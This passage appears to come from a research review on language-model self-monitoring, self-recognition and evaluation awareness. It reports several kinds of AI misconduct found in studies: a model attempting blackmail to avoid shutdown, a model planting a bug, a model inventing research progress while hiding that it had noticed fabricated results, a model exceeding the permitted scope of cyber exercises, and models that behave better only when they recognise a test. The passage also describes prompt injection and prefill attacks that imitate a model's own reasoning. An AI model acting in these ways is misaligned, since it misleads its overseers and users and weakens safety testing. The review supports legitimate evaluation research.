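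Restarts rose from 7.4 to 31.7 per cent, and successful recoveries rose to 14.8 per cent, when the model was told to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic. Training a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts, but each was no more likely to improve the answer, so the model had apparently learned only to announce corrections more often.

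McKenzie and colleagues, who include Graziano, compare a model's recovery from steering with the way people bring their attention back after a distraction. In both cases, something irrelevant takes over, the system returns to its goal, and it has to keep resisting because the distraction is still there. But the researchers call the parallel "suggestive rather than tight", since a model can notice the problem just by reading what it has written.

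The comparison with attention schema theory is weaker still. The study didn't measure where the model's attention went or look for a representation of it. Switching off the 26 features resembles damaging an attention schema, but those features could just as well represent whether an answer fits its question. To support the theory, researchers would need to find a representation of what the model is attending to, change only that, and see whether the model still returned to organising the closet.

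## Whether language models can tell their own words from others'

A robot can identify its own arm in a camera image by sending commands and watching what moves. A language model has no such test for words, because its earlier output appears in the same sequence of text as everything else it reads.

In the coding agent's log, the label on the turn wrongly marks the planted sentence, "All tests pass, so I will delete the old parser", as the agent's own. The agent could still reject it by using any of three abilities:

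| Ability | Catches the planted sentence if | Misses it if |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a style | The wording differs from how the agent writes | The attacker copies the agent's style |
| Spotting an inconsistency | It contradicts the test results | It fits everything else in the log |
| Remembering an intention | The agent had been about to write something else | The agent had been about to write much the same thing |

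An outside observer with the log could do the first two, but the third requires privileged access, meaning information about the agent's own states that someone who sees only its inputs and outputs doesn't have. Many experiments on "self-recognition" don't separate the three.

### Role labels

Before a conversation reaches the model, software divides it into segments labelled by role. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes five common roles: system (the developer's instructions), user, reasoning, assistant (the visible reply) and tool (web pages, files and test results). The role determines how the model should treat the text. The model should follow the user's requests, use tool output as information without obeying any commands in it, and act on its own reasoning without rechecking every step.

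This works only if the model relies on the labels. To test whether it does, Ye and colleagues took ordinary passages from the web and put each one under each of the five labels. They then trained a simple classifier to predict a passage's label from the model's activations. Because the same passages appeared under every label, the classifier could learn only from differences the labels caused.

Researchers applied a classifier to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct labels, the classifier gave the model's reasoning an average 85 per cent probability of being reasoning. This average was 83 per cent when they removed all the labels and 85 per cent when they labelled the whole conversation as the user's. In the latter case, the same passages scored only 2 per cent as user text. In a larger test with four models, messages from real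 users still scored between 76 and 88 per cent as user text after the researchers relabelled them as tool output.

Ye and colleagues conclude that these models don't separately represent "labelled as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning". The readings alone don't quite establish that, because a model could also encode the label in activations that the classifier doesn't use. The models' behaviour is better evidence. Attackers can get a model to break its rules by giving it text that resembles its own reasoning. When the researchers had such text reworded to remove the style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent. The success rate also rose from 9 per cent for the attempts that scored lowest as reasoning to 90 per cent for those that scored highest.

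Those attacks use correctly labelled text written in a misleading style. The planted sentence is mislabelled instead, so judging it by style could protect the coding agent, provided the attacker writes differently from the agent.

### Recognising finished text

The simplest test of style recognition is to show a model a finished text and ask whether the model wrote it. Researchers began doing this in earnest in 2024, with conflicting results. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 could reliably tell its own summaries from people's. Davidson and colleagues found that models mostly picked whichever text they thought was better. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) also describes work in which researchers found a "self-recognition" direction in a small Llama model's activations. By steering along it, they could largely control whether the model claimed to have written a text.

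*Know Thyself?* (2025) reports much worse results. Ten models judged texts written by themselves and each other. With ten possible authors, a model that always denied authorship would be right 90 per cent of the time. Most of the models did worse than that, although they rarely claimed a text as their own. When they had to name the author, they did about as well as chance.

In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the disagreement to how researchers ask the question. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. Models did better when choosing between two texts than when judging one, and better when the texts appeared in the user's message than when they appeared as the model's own earlier turns.

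Tests also confirmed that models tend to claim good writing as their own. When models had to pick their own text from a pair, they were nearly always right if the other text came from a much weaker model, but did worse than chance if it came from a stronger one. In these comparisons, how often a model preferred its own text accounted for 61 to 89 per cent of the variation in how often it recognised that text, depending on the kind of text.

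Some recognition seems to remain after allowing for this. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how well each model would tell its own text from that of an equally strong writer. For pairs of texts in the user's message, 21 of 23 estimates were above 50 per cent, 17 of them clearly so. But for a single text in the model's own earlier turn, which is the coding agent's situation, every estimate was within 5 percentage points of chance.

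A model's activations may contain more information about authorship than its answers do. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) describes a classifier that used activations to distinguish models' summaries of news articles from human ones, even when the summaries were very short. That comparison can't show whether the activations distinguish the model's own writing from other models' writing. A classifier that only detected machine writing would be little help against an attacker who planted a sentence written by another model.

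### Spotting an inconsistency

An inserted passage can also stand out from the text around it. In 2025, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues tested this with 36,000 stories and six leading models (*Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*). One model wrote each story, the same model or another one changed part of it, and the first model then had to find the changed part. The models did consistently better than chance, but their accuracy depended heavily on which two models were involved. They did worse with longer stories, and worst when the change was near the beginning or end.

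When a model's text has been altered, a reader who had never seen the model's work might also find the change by noticing where the writing shifts. To show that a model has special knowledge of its own text, researchers need to compare how well it does on its own work and on other models' work. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with four large open models in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* They altered half of a set of chains of thought, told the models that someone might have changed the reasoning, and asked whether anyone had.

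The models' accuracy at detecting changes to reasoning was usually only slightly above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Even when the second half of the reasoning was deleted, they often did not do significantly better than chance. They were about as good at detecting changes to other models' reasoning as to their own, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Without the warning, they did no better than guessing.

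Napa and colleagues then told the models that someone had changed one step and asked them which one. On a set of general-knowledge and science questions, the models found an irrelevant inserted step 42.5 to 89.5 per cent of the time, but a reworded or missing step only a few per cent of the time. One would expect this from a model that notices odd content but has no record of what it wrote. Such a model might well catch the planted sentence about deleting the parser, since three tests had failed, but would probably miss a sentence that quietly dropped the user's condition about keeping the old version.

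### Text in the model's own turn

Safety researchers often insert text into a model's turn, for example to see whether it will continue misconduct that it appears to have started. The results are less informative if the model can tell that it didn't write the text. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) calls this ability prefill awareness.

Harmful text is a poor test of whether a model can recognise its own words, because the model may reject the text for being harmful without realising that someone else wrote it. Wang and colleagues therefore used 1,527 questions about trivial choices, such as indie games or blockbusters. They asked a model each question in seven wordings and kept the question only if the model chose the same option every time. That left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5.

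They then inserted text in favour of the other option. It went into the model's reasoning, the first 25 words or so of its answer, or a complete earlier answer, after which the user asked for a final choice. Afterwards they asked the model whether all its earlier text was its own, and it had to reply at once without reasoning. Separately, they recorded whether its final choice followed the inserted text. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 were:

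| | In the reasoning | At the start of the answer | As an earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as inserted | 34% | 35% | 9% |
| Flagged, but followed anyway | 11% | 28% | 4% |
| Not flagged, and not followed | 25% | 12% | 28% |

Claude never flagged text that it had written itself. When inserted text began its answer, Claude mostly carried on with the argument, even if it later said that the words weren't its own. When the inserted text was an earlier answer, Claude often returned to its own view without ever saying that someone else had written that answer.

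Wang and colleagues had other models reword the inserted text to find out which cues mattered. For Claude Opus 4.5, a foreign style multiplied the odds of flagging by 4.7, which would raise a 20 per cent chance to about 54 per cent. Text that argued against Claude's preference multiplied them by only 1.7. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, showed no effect of style and a larger effect of preference.

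In all eight models, preference mattered far more than style in whether the model returned to its own view, with odds ratios from 6.5 to 32. This is partly a result of how returning was measured. A model that ignored the insertion and gave its usual answer would always depart from text that opposed its preference and never from text that agreed with it. Departing from the inserted text is therefore weak evidence that a model noticed anything.

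The best evidence about flagging comes from a test in which the writer of the insertions had five of Claude's real answers to imitate. Claude's detection rates fell from 34, 35 and 9 per cent to 6, 0 and 0 per cent. Claude seems to have relied mainly on style, because the insertions still argued for the option it had rejected seven times out of seven, and it should have caught many of them if it reliably remembered what it had been about to say.

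Claude's explanations are less reliable. When it could explain why it had flagged inserted reasoning, in 97 per cent of cases it cited the unusual structure, typically a visible block of reasoning in reply to a casual question. But the unaltered answers that Wang and colleagues print as examples contain the same kind of block, so Claude may have detected the insertions from something else.

The 9 to 35 per cent range is a low estimate of what Claude can do. Letting it reason before replying raised its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on altered and unaltered text) from 72 to 96 per cent on inserted reasoning in one comparison, and from near chance to about 70 per cent on inserted earlier answers. However, models rarely used this ability unprompted. In a separate test of 14 models on ordinary conversations, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on a replaced turn when asked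 only to continue.

Tests on records of real programming work gave more confusing results. Some models were more likely to claim successful attempts as their own, whether or not they had made them. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes cited hidden formatting tags that came from the testing software, and its answers changed when Wang and colleagues removed the tags. A coding agent that correctly disowned the planted sentence might likewise be reacting to stray formatting.

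### Remembering an intention

Lindsey looked for the third ability using concept injection, the method described earlier. Lindsey showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and replaced the answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say the word, Claude typically called it an accident.

Lindsey repeated the conversation but injected the concept of bread while Claude processed the original sentence, before the inserted word. Claude became less likely to call the word an accident. In one case it made up a reason why bread had come to mind, then backed away from it.

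The text of the conversation was the same both times, so a model that judged only from the text would have given the same answers. Claude's internal state before the word appeared was different, so its later answer must have depended on that state. Injecting a different concept didn't have the same effect, so a general disturbance can't explain the result. Injecting the concept of bread after the inserted word didn't have the effect either, but it would have if the concept merely made Claude more willing to accept anything about bread.

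This is the result that the comparator account predicts, if the injection changed a stored prediction of what Claude was about to say.

It is less certain that the stored state was an intention. The injection might have made the original sentence seem related to bread, and Claude might have worked out from scratch what it would have said. Claude could still copy the sentence correctly, so it hadn't misread it, but the injection could have changed its understanding in subtler ways. The effect was strongest just over halfway through the network. Injecting at the layer where Claude best detected injected thoughts didn't produce the effect, so the two abilities probably use different mechanisms.

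A transformer can keep this kind of record because it calculates a probability for every possible next token before one is chosen. Even if someone overrides the choice, later positions can use that calculation through attention. But the network receives no information about who made the choice. If the coding agent would have written the planted sentence anyway, its activations will be the same whether it wrote the sentence or an attacker did. At best, then, a record of the model's intentions separates words it was likely to write from words it wasn't.

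Finished text is harder for a model to recognize as its own for the same reason. When someone pastes an old answer into a new conversation, the model calculates new probabilities in a new context and no longer has the states that preceded the original answer.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found signs that models make a comparison like this all the time. The surprise of a token is

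s = −ln p

where *p* is the probability that the model had given it. A token with a probability of 90 per cent has a surprise of about 0.1, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a surprise of 6.9. The researchers found an internal representation of this quantity, and showed that it affects how certain the model is about what comes next.

They measured that certainty using entropy,

H = −Σ p ln p

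summed over all possible next tokens. It is zero when the model is sure of the next token and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. Five models from different developers answered the same 20 prompts and then read one another's answers. Every model had lower entropy when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The gap was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 at about 70 billion. It was essentially absent before post-training.

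Post-trained models also tended to settle on a topic before writing the first word of an open-ended answer. Inserting an opening on a different topic made their later predictions less certain. This is consistent with the opening disrupting a plan, although any unexpected text could have some of the same effect.

G. and Lindsey found that when someone asks the model whether it wrote a passage, its answer comes from a mechanism separate from this reaction. That mechanism becomes active only just before the model answers. The coding agent could therefore become less certain after reading the planted sentence and still claim to have written it.

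### Wrong explanations

Models often accept inserted text as their own, or explain it wrongly. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, had 19 open models answer simple questions and replaced every "the" with an unrelated word as they wrote. In all 19 models, the tokens after each replacement were more surprising, on average, than those in an untouched answer. The models remarked on the odd word in between 1 and 46 per cent of answers, depending on the model. They said that a word had been substituted in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers.

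Instead, the models blamed a typo, a joke of their own or a mistake in the question. One model, asked how many days there are in a week, produced the word "Rowboat", then apologised and said it had meant to say something else.

Cetoli's experiment made it unusually hard for the models to explain correctly what had happened. Nobody asked them about it, and the replacements continued while they tried to explain. The rise in surprise is also weak evidence that the models recognised words as not their own, because a strange word makes the following text harder to predict regardless of who wrote the word. All the models were small enough to run on a single graphics card, so larger ones might do better.

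Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, inserted the openings of harmful answers into the turns of ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and had the models continue from there. They then asked Lindsey's question: "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" In cases where the insertion had changed whether the model refused the request, an average of 25.3 per cent of the models' replies described the answer as intended.

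That figure should be compared with the rate for unaltered answers, since models sometimes deny writing those too. The best of the ten, Qwen3-14B, claimed about 87 per cent of its unaltered answers and 13 per cent of the altered ones. Models with 4 billion parameters or fewer claimed both at similar rates, or claimed the altered answers more often. Claiming an altered answer is also partly correct, because the model wrote everything after the opening.

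The models that disowned an answer may mostly have been reacting to its harmful content. Llama models usually cited their policies, and Gemma models usually cited a failure of their safety protocols. In six models, Nguyen and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusing requests, and the difference between altered and unaltered answers nearly disappeared in all six. Removing random directions also reduced the difference in several models, so refusal isn't the whole explanation.

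In a more direct test using harmless insertions, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B treated the altered answers almost exactly like unaltered ones, which suggests that they had been recognising harm. The two larger Gemma models could still tell the difference, so they must have been using another cue.

The wording of the question also mattered. When Nguyen and colleagues asked whether anyone had tampered with the answer, the three largest Qwen models nearly always said no, whether or not anyone had. Yet two of those models had disowned many of the same answers when asked whether they meant them. "I didn't mean that" is therefore poor evidence that a model can detect that someone else wrote the words.

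Training the models to answer the first question correctly widened the gap in all six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. It didn't improve their answers about tampering, and it made most of the models more likely to go along with a harmful opening.

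## How self-monitoring relates to situational awareness

Situational awareness is a system's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, such as whether it is taking a test or working for a real user. If the coding agent notices that it didn't write the sentence about deleting the old parser, it has learned something about its own output, and it may also have learned something about its circumstances, since researchers often plant such sentences in tests.

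A language model can learn about its situation from three sources. It learned facts about itself in training, such as who made it and what language models can do. Its current input contains clues, such as the wording of a request or the names of files. It may also have information about its present state, such as how uncertain it was when it wrote a line of code. Self-monitoring needs this third kind of information, but a model can work out much about its situation from training and clues alone.

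Suppose the coding agent opens the billing program and finds that every customer is called "Test User", that the project has no change history, and that a file named "grader" sits next to the date parser. It has learned in training that people test coding agents, and roughly what those tests look like. It could conclude that this is a test without monitoring itself, and an engineer who read the same files would probably agree. The agent could also monitor itself well and miss the test. For example, it might rerun a check because it had registered low confidence in its repair, while assuming that the customers were real.

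Self-monitoring sometimes gives an agent a clue about its situation, as it would if the agent noticed that a sentence planted in its output wasn't what it had been about to write. But models seem to detect such insertions mainly by their style, which an outsider can also see.

Definitions of situational awareness differ on whether it includes a system's knowledge of itself. In their review *AI Awareness*, Li and colleagues use "situational awareness" only for knowledge of the external environment, and call a system's knowledge of its own identity and limits "self-awareness". Safety researchers usually use "situational awareness" for both.

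### The Situational Awareness Dataset

Laine, Chughtai and colleagues (2024), in *Me, Myself, and AI*, built the first broad test of situational awareness in language models. It has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories, which draw on different sources of knowledge:

| Category | What the model has to do | What it mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Answer questions about language models and itself | Training |
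| Influence | Judge what its outputs could affect | Training |
| Identity | Follow instructions that depend on which model it is | Training |
| Stages | Tell whether a text comes from training, testing or real use | Clues, and training to interpret them |
| Self-recognition | Pick out its own writing | Style, or some record of its own states |
| Introspection | Predict features of its own output | Its present state, or general knowledge of models |
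| Anti-imitation | Produce outputs unlike ordinary text, such as two words in set proportions | Control over its own output |

Even the introspection tasks don't require self-monitoring. If a model is asked which word it would begin a reply with, it could answer from general knowledge of how chatbots reply.

All 16 models that Laine and colleagues tested did better than chance. Claude 3 Opus scored highest but was far below a human baseline on some tasks. Models trained as assistants beat the base models they came from, although they did no better on tests of general knowledge. Training a model to be an assistant therefore seems to teach it facts about what it is.

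OpenAI reported that Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, tested GPT-4o, another model from 2024, on three of the dataset's tasks. Apollo found that GPT-4o had moderate knowledge of itself as an AI but was weaker at reasoning about itself when it had to act as an agent. These scores are too old to show where current models stand. The most useful recent figures cover one part of the Stages category, distinguishing tests from real use. Researchers have since built much larger benchmarks for this ability.

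### Models that can describe a trained habit

Some of what a model can report about itself is harder to trace, because nobody told the model. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a habit without describing the habit. One set of examples offered choices between safe options and gambles, and the training answer was always the gamble. When the researchers later asked the model about its attitude to risk, it described itself as a risk-taker. Another model, trained to write code with security flaws, could state that its code was insecure.

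Betley and colleagues call this behavioural self-awareness. They also trained models with backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. The models could sometimes correctly report that they had a backdoor even when the trigger was absent, but by default they couldn't state the trigger.

One explanation is that the model observes its own choices and draws a conclusion from them. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) proposed a simpler one in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-of-Context Reasoning*. They found that this kind of fine-tuning often does little more than add the same steering vector to the model's activations for every input. Training such a vector directly had similar effects, even in experiments with backdoors.

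If the vector represents something like "risk", it will push the model towards gambles and also towards words like "bold" when the model describes itself. The vector then causes both the choices and the description, and the model doesn't need to observe either. That makes behavioural self-awareness look more like a trained association than self-monitoring. The description is still informative, because a model with different training would give a different one, but it describes the model's general behaviour rather than what it is doing now.

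An experimenter could test this by steering the risk-taking model towards caution for a single conversation. If it refused every gamble and still described itself as bold, its description would come from training rather than its present state. If the description changed as well, the result would be harder to interpret, because the steering might have directly changed both the model's choices and its description.

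### Recognising a test

Anthropic noticed in 2024 that Claude 3 Opus, while searching a long document for one out-of-place sentence, wrote that the sentence might have been put there as a joke or to test its attention. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins et al., 2025) tested whether nine models could tell if transcripts came from a test or from real use, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5, was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model worked as an agent.

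Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 newer transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, and its score was

P = (1/K) Σ vₖ

where K is the number of questions and vₖ is 1 if the answer to question *k* was "test" and 0 otherwise. Four such answers out of five give a score of 0.8. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well for one could be nearly useless for another.

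The 12 models had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of the three big American developers beat its predecessors, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best.

The answers depended heavily on the question. On transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motive for the interaction, but it did so about nine times in ten when asked where the same interaction came from. Both answers are reasonable, since a benchmark can set a task that somebody would want done.

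The results also depended on which model had produced the examples of real use, which accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in scores on those transcripts. Every model rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as most like real use. A comparison between two models could therefore partly reflect which models' conversations the researchers collected.

None of this requires self-monitoring, because the models were reading finished transcripts and had the same evidence as any other reader. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on how well models recognise tests unprompted, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to recognise one in the middle of a task. That assumes the models answer honestly, which the researchers did not test.

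### Recognition that stays unspoken

A model may represent that it is taking a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They derived a direction from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then measured how far other prompts lay along this direction.

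In every model, at least one layer separated benchmark questions from ordinary chats with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to benchmark questions showed no sign of test awareness. The internal measure also poorly predicted which answers did. Its correlation with them never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for random directions. Even so, steering four models towards the "evaluator" side made three of them more likely to mention a test.

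The internal measure may partly reflect how carefully and formally a text is worded. The researchers compared real chats with questions from an honesty benchmark, and a direction that responded to this difference in wording could also have separated them. They also found the distinction in base models, before any training as an assistant. One would expect this if the distinction began as knowledge about different kinds of text, which the model later applied to its own situation.

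*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides stronger evidence that such representations affect behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a test in which an email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. While Claude was still reading the prompt, the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space, the part of its activations that it is poised to put into words.

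The researchers then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments, including "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", and ran six versions of the test 30 times each:

| | Normal | Words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude stated that it was in a test | 71% | 3% |
| Claude attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

Recognising the test was therefore one reason for Claude's good behaviour, but not the only one. Claude still declined in 93 per cent of the altered runs, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Removing 28 directions throughout the text could also have impaired Claude's judgement in other ways. Removing the same number of unrelated words would show how much of the effect came from such impairment.

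The representation concerns Claude's circumstances, so it isn't evidence of self-monitoring, even though it is inside the model. In other cases, "fake" can refer to the model's own conduct. When Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a software bug and decided to plant one, "panic" appeared as it changed course and "fake" appeared as it began to write. This is closer to self-monitoring, and a researcher who counted every "fake" as recognition of a test would have misread it.

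Gurnee and colleagues built a more systematic measure from the words "fictional" and "simulation". They averaged the log-probabilities that the Jacobian lens gave these two words and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words such as "recipe" and "guitar". Of about 94,000 places in audits of Opus 4.6, a separate method had flagged 198 where the model seemed to recognize a test without saying so. On those and a sample of the rest, the two-word score distinguished flagged from unflagged places with an AUROC of 0.85. Rewriting test prompts to resemble real use lowered the score on all 11 sets of tests, and eight of the drops were statistically significant.

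The score separated tests from real use less well. Of 16 sets of tests, 12 had a higher average score than real coding sessions, and 10 had a higher average score than real chats. Some tests may be realistic enough to pass for real use. Two words are also a crude measure, since people discuss fiction and simulations in ordinary conversations.

### Measurements from autumn 2026

Developers now routinely report how often a new model recognises that it is being tested. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), most of these figures come from reading the model's chain of thought. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, and had GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, redo the last step with simulated tools. Apollo Research separately tested Astra in six environments designed to elicit deception or sabotage.

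Anthropic also used internal readings for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings linked the model's recognition of a test to a choice it made.

| Model | Measure | Rate |
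|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mentioned a test, simulated coding work | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Mentioned a test, simulated coding work | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Mentioned a test, Apollo's environments | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Mentioned a test, Apollo's environments | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Mentioned a test, Apollo's environments | 50.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Scored 6 or more, audits | 36% |
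| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Scored 6 or more, audits | 43% |

Newer models have higher rates on each measure, but rates on different measures can't be compared. Astra's rate varied from under 10 to over 50 per cent, depending on the test and the amount of reasoning. The simulated coding work began from real tasks, so it contained fewer clues than an invented scenario. Even so, a judge model asked to pick the real record from a pair did better than chance, choosing Astra's simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time rather than 50 per cent.

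### Warnings to users and the meaning of test results

A system can be more useful if it knows its own state and situation. A coding agent that noticed it was unsure about a repair could warn the user before deleting the old parser, although the forecasts of success described earlier are not yet reliable enough for this. A model that had accidentally learned to write insecure code might say so if asked.

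The user benefits only if the model passes the information on. Gurnee and colleagues report that during one audit, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for news about AI research and received fabricated results. "Fake", "injection" and "fraud" appeared in its J-space, so it had apparently recognised the problem. But its reply didn't mention the suspicious results, and it described research progress that it had made up.

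Recognising tests causes a different problem, because a developer wants to know how a model will behave when it isn't in one. Suppose a model recognises a share *q* of tests, misbehaves at rate *a* when it does and at rate *b* when it doesn't. The test will show a rate of

M = qa + (1 − q)b

If a model recognises 80 per cent of tests, never misbehaves in those, and misbehaves 5 per cent of the time otherwise, its misbehaviour rate will be 1 per cent in testing and 5 per cent in real use, provided that it doesn't mistake real use for a test. Tests can also overstate the rate. If the model is careless when it thinks nothing is real, and misbehaves in 10 per cent of the tests it recognises but 2 per cent of the time otherwise, the rate will be 8.4 per cent in testing and 2 per cent in real use.

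Correcting a result for test recognition requires knowing how often the model recognised tests, whether recognition made it behave better or worse, and by how much. The Mythos 5.2 figures came with little or no estimate of the effect on behaviour, which is cheema's complaint about them.

The limited evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, but that this recognition had only modest effects on its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' statements about being in a test had little effect on what they did. It also cites Nayan and colleagues' finding that the abilities to recognise a test, act on that recognition and control it vary independently.

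In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice reports a much larger effect from a small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes this as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2. Given a task with an illegitimate shortcut, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57 and 53 per cent). The result is tentative, since peralice chose the line that had seemed most revealing in earlier work and tested it in one environment. The experiment also measures how the model responds to being told about a test, not whether it can recognise one.

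Evaluators have already discounted or withheld results for this reason. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported that Apollo couldn't rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed low rates of deception partly because it recognised the tests. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's decision not to publish full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5. The set contained many variants of only three scenarios, and the model had often stated that they were tests. Heidari and colleagues describe how an outside evaluator declined in 2026 to give any assessment of one leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being in a test. Apollo did assess GPT-6 Astra, but concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way.

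A partial remedy is to exclude runs in which a model mentions a test. In the simulated coding work, OpenAI found 53 per cent fewer serious problems with Astra than with Sol, and about 57 per cent fewer when it counted only tasks on which neither model had mentioned a test. The runs that mention a test therefore don't explain the improvement, but it could still be due to models recognising tests without saying so.

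A model's belief that it is in a test can be wrong. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra sometimes went beyond the permitted scope of simulated cybersecurity exercises. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If it exceeded the scope only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, the results would be much weaker evidence about how it would behave in real settings. But in earlier security incidents, other developers' models wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated, and then went beyond their permitted scope.

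## How reports and self-models can be checked

A company that uses the coding agent will want to ask it whether it is confident in a repair, whether it thinks it is being tested, and whether anything has interfered with it. To check answers like these, researchers have compared models' reports with what the models do next, with the computation behind that behaviour, and with the reports models give when there is nothing to detect.

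### Predicting one's own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asked models to predict their own behaviour. A typical question was whether the model would give an even or an odd number if asked to continue the series 1, 4, 6. The researchers then gave the model the series in a separate conversation and compared its answer with the prediction. They asked about a property of the answer because a model asked for the answer itself could ignore the hypothetical and just continue the series. The model had to predict without writing out any reasoning.

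A model can predict its own behaviour well without introspecting. If it nearly always continues a series with an even number, for example, it can score well by always predicting "even". Binder and colleagues therefore compared each model's predictions about itself with two alternatives: always predicting the most common answer, and the predictions of a second model trained on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. If the first model predicts itself better than both, it may have privileged access to its own states.

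Before training, models predicted their own answers about as accurately as they would have by always giving the most common answer. Training on 30,000 examples raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent on question sets it hadn't trained on. Llama 3.1 70B, trained in the same way, predicted its own answers 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted them, although GPT-4o was generally more capable and had trained on Llama's answers.

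Binder and colleagues then changed a trained model's behaviour by fine-tuning it further, without any questions about the model itself. The model's predictions of its own behaviour shifted to follow the change, which memorised facts about its old answers couldn't explain.

They suggest that the model may silently work out its answer and then report a property of it. That would give it access to what it is about to say, but not necessarily to how it reached that answer. The ability was also narrow. Models had trouble predicting long outputs such as stories, so it would be of little use to a coding agent trying to predict an hour of its own work. The training also didn't help models with related tasks such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

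### Similar models

A model may predict its own behaviour better than another model can just because its guesses and its behaviour come from the same general tendencies. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raise this problem in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. Similarly, someone from Glasgow can probably guess another Glaswegian's choice of words better than a Texan can, without any access to the other person's thoughts.

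They tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences, most of which differed only in that one was grammatical and the other wasn't. They measured each model's preference directly from the probabilities it gave the two sentences:

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

Researchers also asked each model which of two sentences was better English, and compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers. If a model answers by consulting its own knowledge of grammar, its answers should match the probabilities it assigns to the sentences themselves more closely than they match those of a nearly identical model. Some of the models tested differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

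Suppose that model A's answers have a correlation of 0.5 with its own probabilities and 0.3 with model B's. The gap could come from A's privileged access to its own probabilities or from differences between the two models. If A's answers also have a correlation of 0.5 with the probabilities of its near twin, the gap reflects only how different A and B are.

Song and colleagues found no sign of privileged access. The models judged grammar well, whether measured by their answers or by their probabilities, but the two measures often disagreed about individual sentences. On the 294 sentence pairs where the models differed, a model's answers did not match its own probabilities significantly better than they matched those of nearly identical models or other models in its family.

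However, this comparison could miss weak access. Suppose A draws on its own probabilities imperfectly, so that its answers have a correlation of 0.5 with them, and its twin's probabilities have a correlation of 0.95 with A's. A's answers should then have a correlation of about 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.475, with the twin's probabilities, and a difference of 0.025 is easy to miss. Testing only sentences on which the twins disagree would give a clearer answer. The frequent disagreement between the two methods is better evidence that models don't answer questions about grammar by drawing on the knowledge they use to write.

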